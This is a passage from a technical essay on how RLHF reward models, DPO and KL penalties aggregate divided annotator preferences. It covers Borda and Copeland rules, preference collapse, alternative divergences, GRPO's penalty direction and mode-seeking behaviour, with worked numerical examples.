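If developers remove C from the comparisons, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, and no annotator preferred C to B.

C doesn't have to disappear for this to happen. If C makes up a share s of the sampled responses, B's Borda score exceeds A's by 0.5s − 0.1, however the remaining share divides between A and B. B therefore wins if C is more than a fifth of the sample, and A wins below that. More data wouldn't change this, because the formula already uses exact win rates.

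Near-duplicates change these shares by accident. Developers usually sample responses from a language model, which tends to produce many paraphrases of a few answers. Suppose the sample starts with one copy of each response, and three paraphrases of B are then added. C's share falls from a third to a sixth, and A overtakes B because the sample now contains more copies of B.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. It places responses in a space where similar ones are close together, and weights each response by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other. Paraphrases then share the weight that a single response would get. But somebody still has to choose the space and the distance measure. In the example, that choice would determine whether C's weight is above or below a fifth, and so whether A or B wins.

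How often this matters in practice is uncertain. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated it from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as competing responses. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about a fifth, and the top option for 136. For half of those 306, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from equal sampling was enough to change the ranking.

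One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda score ranked the third of the four options first, although each political group ranked it second or third. Shifting the sampling distribution by 0.2 changed the winner. These are simulated comparisons between a few fixed options, and the ranking stayed the same for four fifths of the questions. Open-ended prompts have many more possible responses, so sampling could affect the ranking more, but the survey data can't show how much.

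### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, A's 60% wins over B and C become 100% wins. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the reward model ranks A first. Because A never loses, this fit needs the small penalty on large scores. Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is Copeland's rule. Using majority labels changes only the data, not the loss or the divergence, and C's share of the sample no longer affects the order of A and B.

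A dataset follows Copeland's rule exactly only if the recorded verdict always matches the population's majority, and the verdict of a small panel often doesn't. Suppose a new panel of random annotators judges each pair in the example. A panel of one gives the ordinary Borda result. A panel of three prefers A to B about 65% of the time. The average win rates are then 0.65 for A and 0.68 for B, so B still wins. With a panel of five, they are 0.68 for A and 0.66 for B, so A wins. A developer who went from three annotators per pair to five, perhaps just to get cleaner labels, would reverse the result.

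Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Copeland's rule and the Borda score both depend only on win rates, so a developer could keep the percentages by training a model to predict every P(x, y), and choose the rule afterwards. They also prove that, among rules that award points by rank position, only the Borda score can be computed from win rates. Counting first choices, for example, requires more information. Two annotators who rank the responses B, A, C and C, A, B split evenly on every pair, and so do two who rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. But A is nobody's favourite in the first case and one annotator's favourite in the second. Comparison data with no record of who gave which label therefore can't show what share of the population ranks each response first.

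### Why comparisons hide strength of preference

A fitted reward can differ from the average of the annotators' private rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The grant information is a small nuisance to them but could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. Including it therefore gives a higher average reward, but the fitted reward favours leaving it out because most customers prefer answers without it.

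No better algorithm could recover the average reward from the same labels. Suppose everyone gives response A a reward of 0. In one population, half the annotators give B a reward of 3 and half give it −1, for an average of 1. In another, half give it 1 and half give it −3, for an average of −1. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, both populations split evenly between A and B, so a method that uses only the labels cannot distinguish them.

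The problem remains even when annotators choose inconsistently, which gives their choices some information about how strong their preferences are. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer one response, by 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 lower than the alternative. The average reward gap is −0.6. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, that response still wins 56% of comparisons. A population in which everyone prefers it by 0.24 would also produce 56%. The reward model assigns a gap of 0.24 in both cases, so it gets the sign wrong for the divided population.

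The fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when the majority agrees with the average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where 60% of annotators value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. The Borda score still ranks b first, for the same reason that B won the 60/40 example.

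The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition reasonably describes annotators who make random mistakes. It fails when some responses are more divisive than others, which is typical of political and moral questions.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximise average reward. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, so no data can reveal the constant. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give a ranking that doesn't depend on it. This rules out, for example, maximising the reward of the worst-off group. The argument requires rewards to be comparable between people, and the Bradley–Terry model treats a person who chooses very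 consistently as caring a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious about the average, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Direct preference optimisation and annotator identities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It replaces r(y) in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), a reward defined by the policy itself. If the policy can take any form, every response again has a free score and the same proof applies. Shirali and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, responses with higher Borda scores end up with higher probability relative to the reference model. A response with a high Borda score can still be rare in the trained policy if the reference model almost never gave it.

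*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* also describes DPO as minimising forward KL, but between different distributions. Its target is the policy that would be optimal for the reward, whereas the target in the derivation above is the annotators' split on each pair. Neither target is the distribution of answers that annotators would write, so forward KL in DPO doesn't produce the linear pool.

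Shirali and colleagues also examine what developers could learn by recording who gave each label. The least demanding option is to record only which pairs of labels came from the same person. Repeated labels help distinguish people who waver from groups with consistent but different preferences, so developers can use them to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people and add a correction to DPO's predicted win rate. In a simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle and three types of user with different favourites, ordinary DPO preferred responses in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards the two outer positions with the highest average reward.

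If every type of user labels every pair, developers can recover the average reward exactly, at least for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They do this by keeping only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose two types are equally common, and one prefers x to y by 3 while the other prefers y to x by 1, so the average gap is 1 in favor of x. The odds of choosing x are e³ for the first type and e⁻¹ for the second. Multiplying them gives e², the odds that both choose x rather than both choosing y. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of types gives 1, the correct average. The ordinary fit, based on x's overall win rate of 61%, gives 0.45.

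In this example the types agree only 29% of the time, so the method discards most of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on such labels and always finds the policy with the best average reward must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The method also depends on people sometimes choosing against their own preference. If they always chose what they preferred, the types would never agree on a disputed pair, and the method would have no data about it.

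They tested the method on the language model Llama-3-8B, using three simulated annotator types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary training, and DPO improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains are modest. The researchers also generated labels repeatedly until the types agreed, which would be expensive with people. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabeling the data. This uses all the comparisons but requires developers to know the types and to train and store several models. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how the types are distributed.

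Anonymous labels can still show that a conflict exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons in which some labels favoured the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the data did not indicate which criterion applied. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

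Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores, which is wider where the labels conflict. Judging responses by the low end of that distribution cut the 25% to 13% in the best version, but slightly lowered accuracy on helpfulness. This in effect gives objectors extra weight, which seems sensible when they object that a response is dangerous, but it would also penalise any response that a minority strongly dislikes for other reasons.

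### Reversing a unanimous preference

With free scores, the reward model always preserves unanimous preferences. If every annotator ranks x above y, then any annotator who prefers y to some third response also prefers x to it. So x does at least as well as y against every other response and beats y directly, which gives x the higher Borda score.

A real reward model can't set each response's score separately. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed numerical features. A reward model is linear in this sense when only its last layer is trained. They proved that such a model can rank y above x even though every annotator prefers x. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of others, so replacing the logarithm in the loss wouldn't prevent this failure.

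Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one annotator. There are three responses with two features each: X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 0) and Z = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's reward is half the first feature plus the second, which gives X 0.5, Z 0.05 and Y 0. The reward model is linear, and its squared weights must sum to one. The annotator's own weights, rescaled to fit this constraint, would rank all three responses correctly with a total loss of 1.68. But the best fit has weights of about (0.998, 0.055) and a loss of 1.34. It scores Z at −0.09, below Y's 0.

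The fit gets the order of Z and Y wrong because those responses are so similar that the error adds little to the loss. X is far from both, and putting nearly all the weight on the first feature makes the model more confident about X's two wins. This trade-off exists because the weights are limited. Without the limit, the model could scale up the annotator's own weights and become confident about every comparison.

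Reward models don't usually have such a strict limit, but disagreement creates a similar one. When annotators split on a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, because it makes some of their labels very improbable. If they disagree on enough pairs, this keeps all the weights small, and the reward can fail to reflect a unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in the original counterexample, some linear reward would have reproduced the majority's preference on every pair. The model could have ranked the responses correctly, but the loss favoured a different ranking.

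More flexible models don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reversal can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Three annotators are enough in both cases, but the number of responses in their examples grows with the model's flexibility, from four for a linear reward to eight for a quadratic one. The proofs establish that a reversal is possible, not how common it is in reward models with billions of parameters. Such models can also learn their features during training, whereas the linear analysis assumes the features are fixed.

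Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide the comparisons. A reversal would then give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

Developers could change either the fitting method or the data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm for linear rewards that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry fit, on both simulated and real data. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of loss and change which pairs annotators compare. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between paired responses are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions of the feature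 space. Even then, the fitted reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

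## The penalty for leaving the reference model

A reward model only scores responses. The last step of training turns those scores into probabilities by maximising the average reward minus β times the reverse KL from the policy to the reference model. This objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability the policy assigns to each group's favourite response.

### The policy that maximises the objective

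For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The inner denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum Z and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π || π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero at π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Training multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

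Now suppose the reward is a weighted average of the groups' own rewards, Σ w_i r_i. If group i had trained a model alone, its policy π_i would be proportional to π_ref exp(r_i/β). The weights sum to one, so

π*(y) ∝ Π_i ( π_ref(y) exp(r_i(y)/β) )^(w_i) ∝ Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i).

The policy trained on the groups' average reward is the logarithmic pool of the policies each group would have got alone. The penalty strength, β, controls how strongly those policies favour one response over another, and so how far the pooled probabilities depart from the groups' shares of annotators. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B by 1 unit of reward and 30% prefer B to A by the same amount, so the average gap is 0.4 in A's favour. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the pooled policy chooses A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

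Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use this result to combine models without retraining. They tuned copies of Llama-2-7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then pooled the copies' probabilities one token at a time. With equal weights on the three objectives, this gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the copies' parameters.

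If the models were trained separately with different penalty strengths, the pool adds up w_i r_i/β_i. A 30% group whose model used β = 0.1 would get a weight of 3, against 2.3 for a 70% group whose model used β = 0.3, so a technical setting can give the smaller group more influence. Vojnović finds the same division by β in networks of models that observe one another, with a model's share of the network's long-run attention in place of its population share.

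The equivalence with the logarithmic pool holds only if the reward is an average, and the usual reward model doesn't produce an average, because it ranks responses by Borda score. Developers who estimate each group's rewards separately don't have to average them either. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a family of rules that runs from the average to leximin, which puts the worst-off person first. Suppose the 70% group gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, and the 30% group gives them 0, 1 and 0.6. The averages are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, so A is best. The lowest rewards are 0, 0 and 0.6, so leximin chooses the compromise, C. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference model, A gets 72% of the probability if training uses the averages, and C gets 99.5% if it uses the lowest rewards.

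### The reference model as an extra voter

The formula for π* can also be read as a logarithmic pool of the reference model, with weight 1, and the softmax of the rewards, with weight 1/β (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*). The reference model acts as an extra voter, whose weight equals that of all the annotators together at β = 1 and is a tenth of theirs at β = 0.1.

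These weights sum to more than one, so the result can be more lopsided than either input. If the annotators and the reference model both favour A by 70 to 30, the optimum at β = 1 gives A a probability of 84%.

For a 70/30 vote between two responses, the fitted score gap is log(0.7/0.3), and the odds of A in the trained policy are the reference model's odds multiplied by (7/3)^(1/β):

| Reference model (A/B) | A at β = 10 | A at β = 1 | A at β = 0.1 |
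|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 52% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90/10 | 91% | 95% | 99.998% |
| 10/90 | 11% | 21% | 99.8% |

With an even reference model and β = 1, the result matches the annotators' proportions exactly. With a strong penalty, it stays close to the reference model's original probabilities. In the bottom row at β = 1, A gets only 21% although 70% of annotators prefer it. The reverse KL penalty is therefore not majoritarian in itself. It pulls the result towards the reference model, and the majority's preference dominates when β is small.

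Developers usually set β low. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range and calculate that at 0.1 an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. In the 70/30 vote, β = 0.01 would leave the minority's response with less than one chance in 10^36. These figures assume that the rewards stay on the scale the Bradley–Terry fit gave them, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

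Even at β = 0.1, where the 70/30 vote multiplies A's odds by about 4,800, the reference model can outweigh the annotators when the responses are whole texts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a text's probability is a product over its tokens and so shrinks exponentially with length. If the reference model gives each token a probability of one half, a text 13 tokens longer than another is about 8,000 times less likely, which is enough to cancel the vote. But this compares exact wordings, and an opinion's probability is the sum over all the ways to word it, so a long answer may express a common opinion even if each wording is rare.

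*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies objectives with several reference models and KL penalties in both directions. As with annotators' answers, reverse KL combines the references into their logarithmic pool and forward KL into their linear pool. If each group had its own reference model, a response that only one group gives would keep some probability in the pooled reference under forward KL, but almost none under reverse KL.

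### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a policy practically ignores the minority's preference, and they trace this to the reference model. If that model gives one of two responses almost no probability, the optimum at β = 1 does too, even when the reward model represents the annotators' preferences perfectly. They drew two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model's split between the two was usually close to 0/100, while the reward model's was much more even.

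This explains only some collapses. When β is small, the majority's response wins even if the reference model rarely gives it, as the bottom row of the table shows. And with a reference model that gives both responses equally often, which Xiao and colleagues would regard as unbiased, a β of 0.1 still leaves the minority's response with a probability of 0.02%.

Their remedy is to make the policy equal the softmax of the rewards, which they call preference matching. They looked for a term R(π(y)) that developers could add to the reward to make the softmax optimal. The optimality condition becomes a differential equation for R, and its only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, is R = −log π(y). The average of this term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are. One can check the result directly, since

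Σ π(y) ( r(y) − log π(y) ) = log Σ exp(r(y)) − KL(π || softmax(r)),

which is largest when π is the softmax. For two responses this returns the 70/30 vote exactly. It amounts to setting β = 1 and replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution.

With three or more responses, the policy matches the reward model but may not match the annotators. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The fitted scores are 1.24, 1.55 and 0, and their softmax gives A 38%, B 51% and C 11%. Preference matching therefore does not reproduce the shares of annotators who like each response best, which are 60%, 40% and 0%.

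The reference model also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B without it, the model's perplexity, a measure on which fluent text usually scores low, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. They suggest the cause is the number of possible texts. A sensible response that scores 10 points above every meaningless one is 22,000 times as likely as each of them, but OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens, so the meaningless texts together would take nearly all the probability.

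Their working version uses the reference model as a filter. If a response's probability under the reference model is above a threshold, training rewards entropy and otherwise ignores that probability. Below the threshold, the ordinary penalty applies. To test this, they sampled two responses per prompt and measured the KL divergence from the trained model's split between them to the reward model's split. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

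The improvement still leaves a large mismatch. A model would score 1.57 if it always put all its probability on one response and the reward model gave that response 21%. Part of the remaining mismatch probably comes from comparing exact wordings, since a difference in length alone can make one of two texts far more likely. In the Llama setting with the lowest mismatch at β = 1, the method also increased the average response length from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6. These experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then.

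Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but divide the penalty in two. The reverse KL from π to π_ref is the cross-entropy between them, which penalises responses the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy of π. The usual objective gives both parts the weight β. If the entropy has its own weight τ, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/τ) exp(r(y)/τ).

With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, a 90/10 reference model moves the 70/30 vote only to 74/26. The standard penalty gives 95/5 at β = 1 and nearly 100/0 at β = 0.1, so no value of β keeps the result this close to the vote.

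The new optimum is also the standard one raised to the power β/τ and rescaled. Raising 99.98/0.02 to the power 0.1 returns 70/30, so in principle the annotators' proportions can be recovered after hard optimisation, even though it compresses them into very small probabilities. Users can't easily undo this compression with the temperature setting that many interfaces offer, because that setting flattens one token's distribution at a time. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, text quality dropped quickly at temperatures above 1, but it dropped much less with their method, which flattens the distribution over whole responses.

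A setting between the standard penalty and full proportionality (τ = 1) worked best on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. One suggested reason is noise in the data. The dataset's annotators disagree about 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that disagreement is random error, which overweighting the majority helps to remove.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of minority views, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome so that probabilities become proportional to rewards. The 70/30 table supports this diagnosis. With an even reference model, raising the penalty's weight β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the majority's share from 99.98% to 70%. Slocum and colleagues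 identify a narrower fault in the penalty, which is that a single weight controls both how varied the policy is and how closely it follows the reference model, so developers can't increase one without the other.

### Replacing reverse KL with another divergence

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) proposed using other f-divergences as the penalty, to balance reward against variety. For a smooth f whose slope f′ always increases, the optimum is

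π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( r(y)/β − c ),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′ and the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. For reverse KL, (f′)⁻¹ is an exponential, and the formula reduces to π*. For forward KL, it gives π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant above the highest reward. For the Pearson chi-squared penalty, Σ (π − π_ref)² / π_ref, the ratio of π to π_ref is a straight-line function of the reward, cut off at zero.

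Xiao and colleagues argue that none of these replacements removes the reference model's bias, because π_ref still multiplies everything. Solving the formula for the 70/30 vote supports them:

| Penalty | Even reference, β = 1 | 90/10 reference, β = 1 | Even reference, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 70/30 | 95/5 | 99.98/0.02 |
| Forward KL | 68/32 | 94/6 | 94/6 |
| Chi-squared | 61/39 | 94/6 | 100/0 |

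The choice of penalty makes almost no difference in the middle column. Only reverse KL returns 70/30 in the first column, which is why Xiao and colleagues say the bias gets worse under the other penalties.

However, their proof has a gap. It leaves out the constant c and rescales the probabilities at the end. This is valid for reverse KL, where subtracting a constant inside the exponential is the same as dividing by one outside it. *Beyond Reverse KL* similarly points out that the normalising constant cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula under reverse KL but not under other divergences. Without c, adding the same number to every reward would change the forward KL policy, even though it can't change which policy is best. Restoring c doesn't fix the problem with the alternatives, as the middle column shows, but then the effect of the rewards can't be calculated separately from the reference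 model.

The penalties differ more in the last column. Under reverse KL, the minority's share shrinks exponentially as β falls, while under forward KL it shrinks roughly in proportion to β. With an even reference model, the majority's response passes 99% once β is below 0.18 under reverse KL, but only below 0.017 under forward KL. Under the chi-squared penalty, the minority's share is zero once β is below 0.21.

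Forward KL therefore slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that under a KL penalty or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, the best option gets nearly all the probability once its lead in reward is large enough relative to β. The paper studies models learning mathematics from checkable answers, where the options are ways of solving a problem. The theorem uses only the rewards and the reference distribution, so it also covers a vote between opinions.

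### Combining groups under each penalty

Shi and colleagues derive what each penalty does to several groups at once. If every group's policy is optimal for its own rewards, the formula can be reversed to recover those rewards from the policy. Averaging them and solving again gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( Σ_i w_i f′( π_i(y) / π_ref(y) ) − c ).

This generalised mean transforms each group's ratio to the reference model by f′, averages the results and transforms back. Reverse KL transforms by a logarithm and gives the geometric mean, in which the reference model cancels out. Forward KL transforms by a reciprocal and gives a kind of harmonic mean. Chi-squared transforms by a linear function and gives the arithmetic mean, provided it has cut no probability to zero.

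In the three-response example from the discussion of pooling, the 70% group's policy is (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) and the 30% group's is (0.02, 0.80, 0.18). With a uniform reference model, the results are:

| Penalty | Mean of the groups' policies | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | geometric | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Forward KL | harmonic type | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Chi-squared | arithmetic | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

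Minimising the forward KL averaged over annotators' answers gave the linear pool, which preserves the minority's favourite. When forward KL is instead the penalty for leaving the reference model, that favourite gets 3% of the probability and the compromise gets 88%.

The figures for forward KL depend on the constant c, which requires a sum over every possible text. Shi and colleagues therefore drop c when they combine real models, which leaves an ordinary harmonic mean. Rescaled to sum to one, that mean is (0.23, 0.10, 0.66), which gives both groups' favourites noticeably more probability than the exact rule does.

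The comparison comes out differently if the rewards stay fixed instead of the groups' policies. Take the average rewards from the leximin example, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model:

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Forward KL | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Chi-squared | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

Forward KL is now the best of the three penalties for B, the minority's favourite, and chi-squared is the worst. The order was the opposite when the policies were fixed.

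The results differ because the same policy implies different rewards under different penalties. Here is how strongly the 70% group must prefer A for (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) to be its best policy:

| Penalty | Preference for A over C | Preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.5β | 3.7β |
| Forward KL | 1.4β | 16.3β |
| Chi-squared | 3.7β | 4.7β |

Forward KL heavily penalises pushing a response's probability close to zero, so a group that still gives B only 2% must dislike B intensely. The 30% group must dislike A just as much, so the average reward favours C by a wide margin. Fixing the policies therefore implies much stronger dislikes under forward KL than under the other penalties. When the rewards are fixed instead, the dislikes are the same under every penalty, and forward KL keeps B's probability from getting close to zero.

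The fixed-reward comparison applies to most developers, who have a reward model and choose which penalty to use when training against it. For them, switching to forward KL would leave somewhat more probability on unpopular responses. The fixed-policy comparison applies to someone who merges models that different groups have already trained, or who represents each group by the policy it would endorse.

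The chi-squared penalty also shows why the arithmetic mean needs its proviso. With the rewards above, the 70% group's policy would be (0.83, 0, 0.17) and the other group's (0, 0.83, 0.17). Their arithmetic mean gives B a probability of 25%, but the optimal policy for the averaged rewards gives it zero. Once a response's probability reaches zero, the policy can't be used to tell how much the group dislikes it. Shi and colleagues prove that under such penalties no method that sees only the groups' policies can reliably find the best compromise. In their illustration, which has no penalty, each of two groups has a policy that always gives its favourite response. Only one of the two remaining responses is a good compromise, and the policies would be the same whichever one it was.

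Under every penalty in this family, a response with a higher reward gains at least as much, relative to its reference probability, as a response with a lower one. This is because f is convex, so f′ and its inverse are increasing. In the fixed-reward table, A gains most and B least in every row. The order changes in the fixed-policy table only because the implied rewards change. So if a reward model ranks responses by Borda score, responses with higher scores will gain at least as much as those with lower scores under any of these penalties. Developers can use the penalty to control how much probability the losing responses keep, but they have to change the reward to change which responses lose.

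### When the code penalises in the other direction

Developers may not know which penalty they are using. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model, generates several responses to a prompt and compares their scores. Lambert notes that GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss, whereas PPO, an older method, traditionally subtracts it from the reward.

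Vojnovic and Yun show that this placement matters. For each sampled response, GRPO calculates ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Averaged over samples from π, this equals the intended reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref). But training follows the gradient of the loss, and GRPO computes that gradient as if changing π would not change the samples. This gives the gradient of KL(π_ref || π), apart from a constant that has no effect, so GRPO applies a forward KL penalty where training settles. (Vojnovic and Yun call it reverse because it reverses the intended order.) Multiplying each sample's penalty by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one would restore the intended direction.

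Forward KL is gentler on a minority than reverse KL when rewards are fixed, but GRPO also changes the rewards by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With two possible responses and large groups, the size of the gap between their scores then has no effect. A response that 51% of annotators prefer gets the same final probability as one that 99% prefer, as long as the reward model scores it higher. As that response becomes more likely, the scores in each group vary less, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences and weakens the penalty relative to the rewards.

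Vojnovic and Yun prove that the higher-scoring response ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its probability under the reference model, as long as it isn't zero. With β at 0.04, which they cite as the default in a widely used training library, the minimum is 99.8%. Their analysis ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update and describes where training would settle, but real runs may stop earlier. The minimum is lower for smaller groups. For groups of two it is 1 − β, or 96%, so a minority of 49% still gets at most 4% of the answers.

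## Mode seeking and mass covering: when the usual explanation holds

Researchers often blame the loss of minority answers on the direction of the divergence. They argue that preference training minimises reverse KL, which concentrates a model on one peak (or mode) of its target distribution. On this account, the majority's answers form the tallest peak, so the model loses the others, whereas forward KL would have spread it over every peak. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue this way about solutions to checkable problems, writing that reverse KL "theoretically forces the policy to converge on a single high-probability solution".

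The claim about peaks comes from textbook examples in which the model is too simple to match its target.

### One bell curve for two groups

Suppose annotators' answers lie on a scale from gentle to blunt. Seventy per cent cluster around −3 and thirty per cent around 3, and each cluster is a bell curve with variance 1:

p = 0.7 N(−3, 1) + 0.3 N(3, 1).

The model can only be a single bell curve, and training chooses its mean and variance.

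Under forward KL, the best curve has the same mean and variance as the target. The mean is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.2. The variance is 8.56, which is the variance of 1 within each cluster plus 0.7 × 1.8² + 0.3 × 4.2² from the clusters' distances from the mean. This wide curve covers both clusters but peaks in the gap between them. A quarter of its answers fall between −1 and 1, compared with about 2% of the annotators' answers.

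Reverse KL penalises answers that are improbable under the target, so the best curve avoids the gap and sits almost exactly on the majority's peak. The model's probabilities there are about 1/0.7 times the target's, which gives a divergence of about log(1/0.7), or 0.36. The divergence on the minority's peak is about log(1/0.3), or 1.20, and the wide curve's is 0.95. Yet a run that starts near the minority's peak can get stuck there and drop the majority, because any small change to the curve increases the divergence.

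A model made of two bell curves could match the target exactly, and the divergence would then be zero in both directions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of both situations. A single bell curve produced the textbook contrast. With a flexible distribution, which gives each option its own probability, both directions recovered both peaks.

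### Whether a language model is too simple

GX-Chen and colleagues count language models as flexible. This is clearly right for a one-word answer, since a softmax can output 0.7 and 0.3 as easily as 0.99 and 0.01, but it is an idealisation for long answers, because one set of parameters has to handle every prompt.

The usual explanation holds in the cases two papers study. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a target that gives invalid answers zero probability. No ordinary language model can match this target, because a softmax always gives invalid answers some probability. The reverse KL to the target is therefore infinite for every such model, while the forward KL is finite. When a model can't match its target, the paper attributes collapse to reverse KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* also fixes the target and changes only the divergence, and it finds that forward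 KL keeps more of the original model's variety but loses some precision.

The direction of the divergence can matter even for a flexible model, because it determines where the training examples come from. Forward KL is an average over answers sampled from the target, so every minority answer in the dataset produces an update. Reverse KL is an average over the model's own answers, so training gets almost no signal about a minority answer that the model almost never gives.

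### When the target is already concentrated

In preference training, though, the penalty helps to define the target, so developers don't start with a target that contains the minority's share and then choose a direction of KL. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore ask what policy perfect optimisation would reach. With the usual reverse KL penalty, that policy is π*, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Training does minimise reverse KL to π*, but if π* gives the minority's response a probability of 0.02%, a policy that matched π* by forward KL would give it 0.02% too.

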